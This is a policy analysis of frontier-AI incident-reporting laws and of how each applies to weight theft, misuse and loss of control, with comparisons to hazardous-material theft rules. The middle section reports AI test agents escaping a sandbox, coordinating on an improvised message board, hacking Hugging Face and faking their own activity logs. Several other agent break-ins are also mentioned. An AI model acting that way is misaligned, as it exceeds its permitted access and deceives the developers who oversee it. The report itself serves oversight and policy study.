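In her signing memo, Hochul called the changes she had agreed with legislators "certain clarifications" and described 72-hour incident reporting as an addition, although the June version already required it. The amendment that followed greatly narrowed the theft clause by adding California's requirement of death or bodily injury. According to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and the second chamber passed it on 11 March.

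According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, opponents from the technology industry and venture capital spent millions trying to kill the bill or weaken its safety requirements. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Assembly member Alex Bores, called the signing "an enormous win". The Senate's statement does not connect the lobbying to the theft clause in particular. New York may have adopted California's wording mainly so that companies would not have to follow two different definitions.

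### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires much less harm than the American laws do, but it still requires harm. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
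- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

In Europe, one death is enough to make an incident reportable, while the American catastrophic-harm clause requires more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The European list also includes harms that the state laws do not cover. If a model systematically rejected job applicants because of their ethnicity, it could cause a serious incident under the European rules, but not a critical safety incident under California's.

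Article 55(1)(c) applies this definition to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU category closest to frontier models. Their developers must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The definition fits imperfectly because it refers to an AI system, meaning a finished product such as a chatbot, while Article 55 regulates the model inside it. A stolen set of weights has not malfunctioned, and it has not yet led to any of the listed results. On the Act's wording alone, a theft is probably not a serious incident until harm follows.

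The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets reporting times for different outcomes. One of these is a serious cybersecurity breach, including the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which covers both a model copying itself out and a person stealing it. The code lists such breaches separately from deaths, injuries and damage, so a developer that follows it should report a theft even if nobody has been hurt.

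The code probably covers ordinary model theft, though its wording could be read to exclude it. The code refers to incidents in which the involvement of a developer's model led to the breach, and in an ordinary theft the model is stolen but doesn't help the thief get in. But it would be strange for the code to mention exfiltration by people and then exclude most thefts, so a signatory would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

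The larger weakness is that the code is voluntary. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. A developer that has not signed must still obey Article 55, but it can argue that the Act's own definition does not include a theft that has caused no harm. The EU code contains the clearest existing commitment to report stolen weights before anyone is hurt, but only some developers have made that commitment.

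Article 73 creates a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or border control, or as safety parts in products such as machinery. The company that provides the system must report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident occurred, not to the AI Office. If a bank's loan-approval system runs on a frontier model and discriminates illegally, the system's provider may have to report under Article 73 and the model's developer under Article 55. To reduce duplication, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights for medical devices and some other systems that already have equivalent reporting rules. It rarely applies to stolen weights, because a thief does not usually provide a regulated product.

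### Two bills in Congress

Both main federal proposals of 2026 would require developers to report theft even if it has caused no harm. Neither had become law by early December.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would keep the term "critical safety incident" but drop the injury requirement for theft and loss of control. Like the state laws, it would not require injury for deception, so three of its four kinds of incident would be reportable without harm. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, any loss of control of a model, and deception aimed at subverting the developer's controls, except in tests designed to elicit it. Loss of control would be reportable even if it caused no injury or damage and showed no catastrophic risk, so a developer would probably have to report a model that broke out of its test environment and did nothing else.

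The bill would also override the states' rules on incident reporting and replace their narrow definitions of an incident with a broader one. This part of the bill therefore avoids a common objection to federal preemption from supporters of state AI laws, who expect weaker rules to replace the states' own.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill is broader still. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), in a text dated 23 June, would leave the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models pose enough risk to be covered. For those models, a developer would have to report what it knows or reasonably believes about any of the following:

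- a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get unauthorised access to systems;
- unauthorised access to weights, their theft, or an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success;
- a model's attempts to copy weights out of a testing environment by itself;
- abilities that could seriously help someone carry out cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction;
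- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for national security or public safety;
- some near misses;
- anything else the Secretary adds by regulation.

The bill's attempted-theft provision would alert the government while the weights are still safe. If an engineer noticed an intruder only at the last locked server, other developers could look for the same intruder in their own systems. The "credible prospect" test is meant to exclude the hopeless attacks that any large company constantly receives. But developers would apply the test themselves, and they would have an obvious reason to conclude that their defences were never in danger.

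The near-miss provision applies only when a serious event was reasonably likely to happen and failed to happen solely because of something other than the developer's safeguards, such as a user's incompetence. If a model gave a man a workable plan for a chemical attack and he gave up because he couldn't follow the instructions, the developer would have to report it. If a filter blocked the plan before he saw it, this provision would not apply, even if he plainly intended to kill people. This is a sensible way to find out which safeguards are missing, but it is less useful for warning the police about dangerous users, who may try another company's model the next day.

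Requiring reports of new abilities also extends incident reporting to cases where nothing has necessarily gone wrong, such as when a model can find flaws in industrial software. A government might prefer to learn about such abilities through regular risk assessments. California's July 2025 proposal on danger thresholds had a similar purpose, but it would have required a report only the first time a model reached a threshold. Moran's wording could require many more reports, because by late 2026 most frontier models could help with hacking to some extent.

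### China

China's reporting duties come mainly from rules that are not specific to frontier models. Since November 2025, companies that run computer networks in China have had to report cybersecurity incidents that pass a severity threshold based on factors such as financial loss and the threat to national security. A theft of valuable model weights could meet that threshold even if it injured no one.

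China's 2023 measures on generative AI include a separate rule on misuse. If a company that offers such a service to the public discovers a user doing something illegal with it, the company must restrict or stop the service as appropriate, keep records and report to the relevant authority, even if no harm has occurred. This is closer to the early warning that the misuse argument calls for than anything in the American state laws, but it is very broad. Chinese law makes many kinds of political speech illegal, so the rule can also require companies to report dissidents.

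### The definitions in December 2026

No amendment to the definitions in the state laws or the EU Act appears to have taken effect since September 2026. OpenAI has asked California to cover certain hacks by models in training or testing, but this is still a proposal.

By 1 January 2027 and each year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes needed to the statute's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what developers must report. New York's new office can recommend changes to any part of that state's act, but its first report is not due until 2028.

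The table below compares the definitions. "Harm" means an injury, damage or other result that the law lists. The two bills are not in force.

| Kind of event | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and code of practice | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Moran's bill | China's general rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Death or bodily injury required | Act: harm required. Code: no harm required | No harm required | No harm required | No injury required if the incident is serious enough |
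| Failed attempt to steal weights | Not covered | Not specifically covered | Covered if the intruder gained access to the weights | No harm required if the attempt had a credible prospect of success | Not specifically covered |
| Misuse that causes mass harm | Harm required, probably more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Harm required, but one death is enough | Harm required | Covered through dangerous abilities; no harm required | Illegal use is enough |
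| Misuse stopped before it causes harm | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if something other than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm | Illegal use is enough |
| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury required | Act: harm required. Code: a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | No harm required | No harm required | Covered only as a serious cybersecurity incident |
| Model deceives its developer | No harm required, but must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Harm required | No harm required | No harm required | Not specifically covered |
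| New dangerous ability | Not covered | Not covered as an incident | Not covered | No harm required | Not specifically covered |

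## Whether reporting should wait for harm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and took private data. The breach injured nobody, and California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it. The case is the best real test so far of the state's rule, which usually requires a report only after harm occurs.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack. To measure its models' full ability, it had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, got onto the internet and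 searched for the answers.

They guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 10 and 12 July they got into its servers, using leaked login details and previously unknown software flaws, and took a limited amount of private data. The attack did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the correct answers, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found them.

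An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, joined in. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they had improvised a message board inside its systems. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local's account of an independent investigation by METR.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security alerts flagged unusual activity, and the next day OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

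OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet. In early July, heavy activity by the agents caused an outage. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand what it meant, so OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing. The agents rebuilt the board within days.

### The breach under California's definition

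Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the state definition to the breach soon after OpenAI disclosed it. They ruled out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident because those require actual harm. The theft and loss-of-control clauses each require a death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI lost control of its agents.

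The catastrophic-harm clause doesn't cover the breach either, but only because the breach did too little harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the statute lists both kinds of conduct. However, the financial damage was limited, and the clause probably requires more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties.

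That leaves deception, which is reportable without harm if the event meets all of the clause's conditions:

- *The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.* In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They might simply have used every available means of solving the task. METR's investigation later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes this condition much easier to meet.
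- *It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.* This depends on why the agents faked the logs. OpenAI can look for the reason in their written reasoning, but the state can't unless OpenAI shares it.
- *This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.* KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, since OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.
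- *The manner of the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. Most improvements in a model increase the possible consequences of its actions, and this breach was a long way from mass injury.

OpenAI's later statements make it look more likely that the breach met that last condition. The company called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". After writing this, OpenAI would have some trouble arguing that the breach showed no material increase in risk. By the end of August there was a reasonable, though not conclusive, argument that OpenAI owed California a report.

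At a legislative hearing on 10 August, however, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their full findings. The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

The result would probably be the same in New York and Illinois, which use essentially the same definition. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no AI breakout had yet clearly met that definition.

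### Why the EU received a report

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta doubt that even this one was. The breach did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

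Another dispute is whether the reporting rules cover testing. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The duty to report in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. He concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack weakens this argument, since that model was not awaiting release.

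OpenAI had reasons to report even if its duty to do so was uncertain. A released model was involved, and the company had signed the EU's code of practice, which treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable. Reporting also carries less legal risk than a company might fear, because the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

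A developer in a similar position might have a stronger case for not reporting. Suppose it has never signed the code, all its agents run on an unreleased model, and the company the agents break into suffers no lasting damage. The developer could argue that the Act does not cover the test and that, even if it did, the breach would not be a serious incident.

OpenAI's record suggests that reporting depends heavily on the company's judgement. OpenAI also filed a report on its agents' takeover of the German wiki, although *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) finds that episode hard to fit into the Act's definition. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems.

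*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their agents' break-ins insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December. Those investigations might settle whether the Act covers models that escape from tests, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises.

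### Four hypothetical cases

Unlike the Hugging Face breach, the following cases involve a thief or a malicious user. They all take place after the New York and Illinois laws come into force in January 2027.

If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a new frontier model and the developer discovers the theft a week later, none of the three state laws requires a report, because nobody has died or been injured. The duty to report may never arise if the service uses the model only for spying. The EU Act probably does not require a report either. A lawyer could call the theft "serious harm to property", but the developer still has its weights, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague. A developer that has signed the EU code, however, should report the theft when it discovers it.

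Suppose an intruder spends six hours on the server that stores a model's weights, long enough to copy a large model, and deletes part of the access log, leaving no proof of copying. The theft clause in the state laws also covers unauthorised access, so it doesn't require that proof. But the developer would have to report the intrusion only if someone were later hurt and the developer could trace the injury to it, which would be difficult with part of the log missing. The EU code is less clear than for a proven theft, because a signatory would have to decide whether a probable exfiltration counts as a serious cybersecurity breach.

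If a law requires companies to report only confirmed copying of model weights, the companies with the worst logs will have the least to report, because they are the least able to confirm that copying took place. Both bills in Congress avoid this problem by covering unauthorised access to weights.

Suppose a model gives a man expert help with a dangerous pathogen for two weeks. His sister becomes suspicious and calls the police, who arrest him before he has made anything. The state laws and the EU Act would not require the developer to report this, because there has been no harm. Representative Moran's bill would require a report if an attack had been reasonably likely, because the sister, not the developer's safeguards, stopped it. The police already know about the man, but perhaps only the developer can find out why its filters failed and whether other users got similar help.

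If thieves copy a model in March 2027 and a buyer uses it in March 2028 to plan an attack that kills three people, the theft clause then applies because the theft has resulted in deaths. California's duty to report begins only when the developer discovers the connection between the theft and the attack. New York's can begin slightly earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe there is one. The EU duty could also arise, since the Act's definition includes deaths that an AI system indirectly leads to.

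The developer would most likely learn of the connection from the police, after the police found the model on a seized computer and asked whose it was. It would then have to report to one government agency what it had just learned from another. If the police never found the computer, the duty to report might never arise, even though three people had died.

### The case for earlier reports

Arnold and Llerena argue that if developers must report only mass death or damage, governments will learn little that they wouldn't have known anyway. This is slightly overstated, because after a mass poisoning the developer might be the only one who knew that its model had helped. But a report made then would come too late to protect the first victims.

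They also object that a developer often can't tell whether an event meets the conditions until someone has investigated it, and reports exist partly so that events get investigated. The dates of the Hugging Face breach support this objection. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's 15-day deadline fell on 4 August. The detailed findings, including METR's account of the faked logs, came out on 26 August. To meet the deadline, a company would have had to guess whether the incident met the conditions, because waiting until it was sure would have made the report three weeks late.

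Reporting even the late-May observation might have helped. If the law had required a report of any loss of control within 15 days, with or without an injury, one would have been due by mid-June, about four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. A state emergency office might not have known what to do with a report about an agent on a message board. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to write it and somebody senior would probably have had to approve it, so the leaders who dealt with the July outage might have understood what was happening.

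The European Commission likewise says that the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems "aims to detect risks early", although under the Act's definition an incident is serious only once it has led to harm.

Theft of model weights does not quite fit the way people often describe the choice about reporting before harm occurs, which is whether to report near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. When a lorry almost hits a cyclist, the danger is over a second later, but after a theft it continues because the thief still has the copy. Nobody can call the theft a near miss until the model is too old to be dangerous. A government could therefore reasonably want reports of thefts but not of near misses.

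### False alarms and vague terms

A lower threshold has an obvious drawback: governments would receive many reports of events that turn out not to matter. Küsters describes the problem inside the companies. Agents often write out their reasoning, and some of OpenAI's appear to have recognised that what they were doing was illegitimate. But a warning sign that appears across millions of runs is not much use as an alarm. OpenAI first acted on signs from the behaviour of its computer systems, not from the agents' written reasoning.

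Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests found three break-ins among more than 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. If that rough rate held, a million runs would contain about 21 break-ins. A filter that caught all 21 but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other runs would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly 98% of its alarms would be false.

No serious proposal asks companies to report all of those alarms, and a government would be foolish to require it. If the duty to report begins when staff have investigated an alarm and reasonably believe that something happened, the company will filter out most of the false ones itself. The remaining objection is that investigating alarms takes work, but a careful developer has to do that work anyway.

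Vague terms are a bigger difficulty. The injury requirement settles most doubtful cases quickly, and without it much would depend on what "loss of control" means. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes a Google test in which a Gemini model got into three companies' systems by guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise. One could say that Google lost control of the model, or that the model followed its instructions and Google set up the test badly. Arnold and Llerena accept that both "loss of control" and "deception" are hard to define. They would let either trigger a report, but would not make every report depend on proving one of them.

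Theft has fewer borderline cases than misuse, because a developer can usually tell whether someone had permission to open a file, even without knowing what they did with it.

The Office of Emergency Services has a fair point that SB 53 should not cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. An emergency office has no special reason to hear about the theft of OpenAI's payroll records, for example. But in the Hugging Face breach, the attacker was the developer's own model. A definition limited to frontier models and their weights would exclude the payroll theft just as effectively as an injury requirement does.

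### How many near misses there are for each harm

Supporters of near-miss reporting often argue that small events greatly outnumber disasters, so people can learn from small events before a disaster happens. The best-known figures come from factories. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for each accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. In 1969 Frank Bird, using accident reports from 297 companies, put the ratio at one serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses.

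These ratios are less reliable than people usually assume. Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check his figures. Bird's number for near misses came from interviews, which depended on what workers remembered and were willing to admit. The ratio also varies with the type of danger. Stopping people from tripping on stairs does little to prevent an explosion, and BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on ordinary injuries before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005.

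For AI, nobody can calculate such a ratio yet. The nearest thing to a count is the more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents during testing, none of which is known to have injured anyone. Suppose each had the same independent chance *p* of causing an injury. The chance that 80 in a row would cause none is

(1 − *p*)^80,

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the record therefore rules out only injury rates above roughly one in 27. It is compatible with one injury for every 30 such incidents and also with one for every 30,000.

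Even that is generous, because the incidents were not independent. Many of the agents probably had the same training and encountered the same weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. Later models will also be more capable, so a low rate in 2026 would not guarantee a low rate in 2028. There is almost no data on theft, since the two known leaks of leading models involved systems too small to be frontier models today.

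The evidence shows that a harm threshold for reporting would exclude nearly every incident so far. Governments can't predict from this evidence how many warnings they will get before a catastrophe, or whether they will get any.

### How many reports a lower threshold would bring

A rough calculation of the number of reports can assume that there are five large developers, that an official needs four hours to read and follow up each report, and that a full-time official works 1,800 hours a year.

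If the law covered any break-in by a model at another organisation, the known cases of 2026 would have produced about nine reports, one for each organisation: Hugging Face, the three in Anthropic's July disclosure, the three in Google's test, Australia's Medicare statistics portal (breached by an OpenAI agent), and at least one case at Meta. If the law covered every confirmed loss of control, and five developers each had 80 in a year, they would file 400 reports.

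Misuse could produce more reports. Anthropic's 30-day search found 35 biological research efforts. If each of the five developers reported that many a month, they would send 2,100 reports a year, mostly about ordinary science. The table's highest figure is 20,000, which represents the tens of thousands of incidents that Mills described as under investigation.

| What developers must report | Reports a year | Hours of official time | Full-time officials |
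|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage | None known so far | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed theft of frontier weights, without injury | None publicly confirmed so far | 0 | 0 |
| A model's break-in at another organisation | 9 | 36 | Less than 0.1 |
| Every confirmed loss of control | 400 | 1,600 | 0.9 |
| Every biological research effort like those Anthropic found | 2,100 | 8,400 | 4.7 |
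| Every incident under investigation, confirmed or not | 20,000 | 80,000 | 44 |

The assumptions are crude. OpenAI's 80 incidents may not all belong to one year, other developers may have had more or fewer, and a real theft would take much longer than four hours to deal with. But the differences between the rows are large enough to hold even if the estimates are considerably wrong. Removing the injury requirement for theft would add very few reports, and removing it for loss of control would create work for perhaps one full-time official. The excessive number of reports that critics fear would come from requiring reports of unconfirmed events or ordinary research.

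The burden on companies also looks modest. If a report took two working days, or 16 hours, a developer that filed 80 reports a year would spend 1,280 hours on them, less than one full-time employee works in a year. Fuller reports would take longer, especially if lawyers rewrote each one.

### A short list and lighter reports

A legislature could drop the injury requirement for a few kinds of event and keep it for the rest. Gomez and colleagues list three such kinds in their criteria: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, exfiltration of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. They modelled the list on the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

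When Gomez and colleagues tried their full set of criteria on ten incidents, five called for escalation, two for a milder "alert", and three for no action. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which is roughly the kind of case an early warning is supposed to catch. The criteria are meant for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, so a case that doesn't meet them might still deserve a report to the national police. None of the ten incidents was a theft of weights, so that entry on the list remains untested.

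The same criteria treat near misses more lightly. A closely averted incident leads to an alert if it reveals a weakness that could affect other systems or countries. If an intruder almost reached one developer's weights through widely used software, the incident would qualify, because other developers may use the same software. Whether anyone else could act on the information seems a better test than how frightening the event was.

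Another approach is to make the harm threshold lower and more precise. EU rules for banks and other financial firms judge a computer incident's severity by several measures, such as whether it affected more than 100,000 clients, lasted over 24 hours or cost more than €100,000. Gomez and colleagues like these figures because companies can measure them. They suit outages, but the theft of a model interrupts no service and may cost the developer nothing that year, so theft would still need its own entry.

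Arnold and Llerena would scale reporting requirements to the seriousness of the event. Developers could be required to send only a short notice for a wide range of events, and to make more demanding disclosures for those in today's narrow categories. If an urgent report would distract engineers who are still containing an incident, the developer could send a simple notice and add details later. For less urgent matters, it could submit periodic reports, with some information combined or anonymised.

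An episode in Australia shows why a short first notice is useful. Fischer and Presta recount that after OpenAI discovered its agent had breached the Medicare portal, it waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. A rule requiring a few lines at the start would have made it easier to report early.

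The EU code takes an even lighter approach. Hennis points out that signatories must consider near misses when they reassess their risks and safety measures, but don't have to report them. A law could require every developer to keep a log of near misses and show it to officials on request. This would almost entirely avoid flooding officials with reports, but they may not know when to ask for a log if they don't know what is in it.

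GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. Such a rule would have covered the events inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach, if it defined "near miss" clearly enough for the engineers who saw those events to recognise one. The Frontier Model Forum would keep near-miss reporting voluntary.

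Arnold and Llerena suggest choosing reportable events by how much they would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Their examples include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. This would be a worse legal test than the present one, because a developer could always say that it had expected the event. It works better as advice to an agency that can write and revise a list of reportable events. The agency could add a new kind of attack when it first appeared and remove it once everyone understood it.

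## How thefts of pathogens, radioactive material and explosives are reported

California's law requires a developer to report stolen weights only after somebody has died or been injured. American rules require thefts of dangerous pathogens, radioactive material, explosives and controlled drugs to be reported even if nobody has been hurt. These rules are the closest existing parallels to a duty to report stolen weights, because in each case the danger comes mostly from what the thief might do next.

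### Pathogens and toxins

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The list includes the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox, and the poison ricin. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a laboratory that discovers the theft or loss of a select agent to immediately notify law enforcement and either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS).

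The first notice is short and can go by telephone or email. It covers what is missing, how much, roughly when it disappeared, from which room, and which police agencies the laboratory has told or will tell. The laboratory then has seven days to send a fuller account on the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3*.

A "loss" is any failure to account for the material, so the laboratory doesn't have to know whether theft or carelessness is to blame. It must report even if it later recovers the material or identifies who took it. The regulation gives no reason for this, but someone who had a vial of bacteria for a weekend could have grown more, so recovering the vial would not end the danger.

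Laboratories must also report releases, even if nobody falls ill. A release occurs when a worker is exposed to an agent or some of it gets past the main containment barriers, such as through a needle injury or a spill.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and APHIS run together, received no reports of theft, nine of losses and 273 of releases in 2024, the year its latest annual report covers. The FBI was notified of all nine losses. One laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight cases turned out to be record-keeping problems, such as someone using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory.

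Earlier years were similar. Government documents obtained by Judicial Watch (2022), a conservative legal group, show eight losses and 193 releases in 2018, and the FBI found no criminal link in any of the eight losses. Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs* lists 13 losses, 219 releases and no thefts in 2019.

An injury requirement like California's would have excluded all 282 reports from 2024, because none of the losses or releases is known to have hurt anyone. Without such reports, the government would miss some useful patterns. In 2018, for instance, 138 of the 193 releases happened because people handled an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment, a practice that laboratories can correct.

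The reports are also few enough for one official to handle. At four hours each, the estimate used earlier for AI reports, 282 reports would take 1,128 hours, or less than two-thirds of a working year.

### Radioactive and nuclear material

Companies and hospitals that hold radioactive material under a federal licence report its theft or loss to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The deadline depends on how the missing amount compares with a reference quantity for each radioactive substance. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of theft or loss of licensed material*, a holder must telephone the NRC immediately if at least 1,000 times the reference quantity is missing and people outside the holder's restricted areas could be exposed.

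If more than 10 times the reference quantity goes missing, the holder has 30 days to report it and must do so only if the material is still missing. The duty to report immediately, which applies to larger amounts, has no such exception.

A written report follows within 30 days of the call. It covers where the material has probably gone, whether anyone has been exposed, and what the holder has done to recover it and prevent another loss. If the holder later learns anything substantial, it has another 30 days to report it.

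The NRC also has a rule on "loss of control", a term that the state AI laws use for models. A holder of radioactive material must report a loss of control within 24 hours if it causes, or threatens to cause, a dose of more than 5 rems to someone within a day. Five rems is the usual annual limit for a radiation worker. The state AI laws require a report of loss of control only after someone has been hurt.

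The NRC's rules are stricter for the materials used in nuclear weapons. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production* requires anyone licensed to hold a gram or more of plutonium or certain kinds of uranium to report a loss, theft or attempted theft within one hour of discovering it. The one-hour rule excludes "inventory differences", which are differences between the recorded amount and the amount the holder measures. This avoids alarms over small measuring errors, but someone might steal small amounts over time that are mistaken for inventory differences.

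The security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations require a separate notice when a large shipment of radioactive material is lost and then found. The company that sent the shipment must tell the NRC as soon as possible after finding it, and must still send a written report. The company must also report suspicious activity around a shipment by telephone, but no written report is required.

### Explosives and controlled drugs

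The explosives rule is the simplest. *Reporting theft or loss of explosive materials*, from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), requires anyone who discovers a theft or loss from their stock to tell ATF and local authorities within 24 hours. The rule sets no minimum quantity, does not require an injury, and makes no exception for explosives that are later found. The report lists the manufacturer, markings, quantity and size, if known, which would help police recognise the explosives.

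Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Failure to report theft or loss*, anyone who fails to report faces up to a year in prison, and a licence or permit holder who fails to report a theft faces up to five years. California's maximum penalty for an unreported AI incident is a $1 million civil fine. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but a manager who decided not to report would have to serve a prison sentence personally.

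Pharmacies, hospitals and doctors must report thefts and "significant" losses of controlled drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Other security controls for practitioners* gives them one business day to send a written notice to the local DEA office and 45 days to file a complete form. They must report even if the drugs are recovered, according to DEA's *Theft or Loss Q&A*.

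The DEA leaves each business to decide which losses are significant. Its *Reporting Theft or Significant Loss of Controlled Substances* (2023) explains that a manufacturer may continuously lose small amounts through mixing or changes in the air, while repeated small losses from another business could add up to a significant one. The business should consider whether the losses follow a pattern, whether they point to particular people, and whether people are likely to divert the drug.

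Some commenters on the 2023 rule wanted to abolish the one-day notice, calling it arbitrary and redundant. The DEA kept it so that it could act promptly and would have a record of the first report. Because investigations take time, it gave businesses 45 days to file the full form instead of the 15 it had first proposed. This two-step process partly answers the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, because the early notice doesn't have to be complete.

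The DEA received 37,047 of the full forms in 2018, nearly twice the previous section's highest estimate for AI (20,000 reports). An agency can evidently receive that many reports, but the total doesn't show how many the DEA investigated.

| Material | What triggers a report | First deadline | Who receives it | Injury required? | Does recovery cancel the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents | Any theft or loss | Immediately | CDC or APHIS, and law enforcement | No | No |
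| Radioactive material, larger amounts | Theft or loss that could expose people | Immediately | NRC | No, possible exposure is enough | No exception stated |
| Radioactive material, smaller amounts | Theft or loss | 30 days | NRC | No | Yes, if found before the report is due |
| Plutonium and certain kinds of uranium | Theft, loss or attempted theft | One hour | NRC | No | No exception stated |
| Explosives | Any theft or loss | 24 hours | ATF and local authorities | No | No exception stated |
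| Controlled drugs | Theft or significant loss | One business day | DEA | No | No |

### Sharing reports between countries

Stolen material, like stolen model weights, can cross borders. Since 1995 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run the Incident and Trafficking Database, through which governments tell one another about thefts, losses and illegal sales of nuclear and other radioactive material. Reporting is voluntary, and more than 140 states take part. By the end of 2024 the database held records of more than 4,000 incidents dating back to 1993. The IAEA linked about 350 of them to trafficking or malicious use.

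A similar database for AI could help a government recognise an intruder who had already stolen from a developer in another country. It would be less useful against states, which are the most capable thieves and would be unlikely to report thefts they had ordered. Governments might also hesitate to tell rivals which of their companies had weak security. But the IAEA's experience shows that countries with poor relations can share some information of this kind.

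### When nothing goes missing

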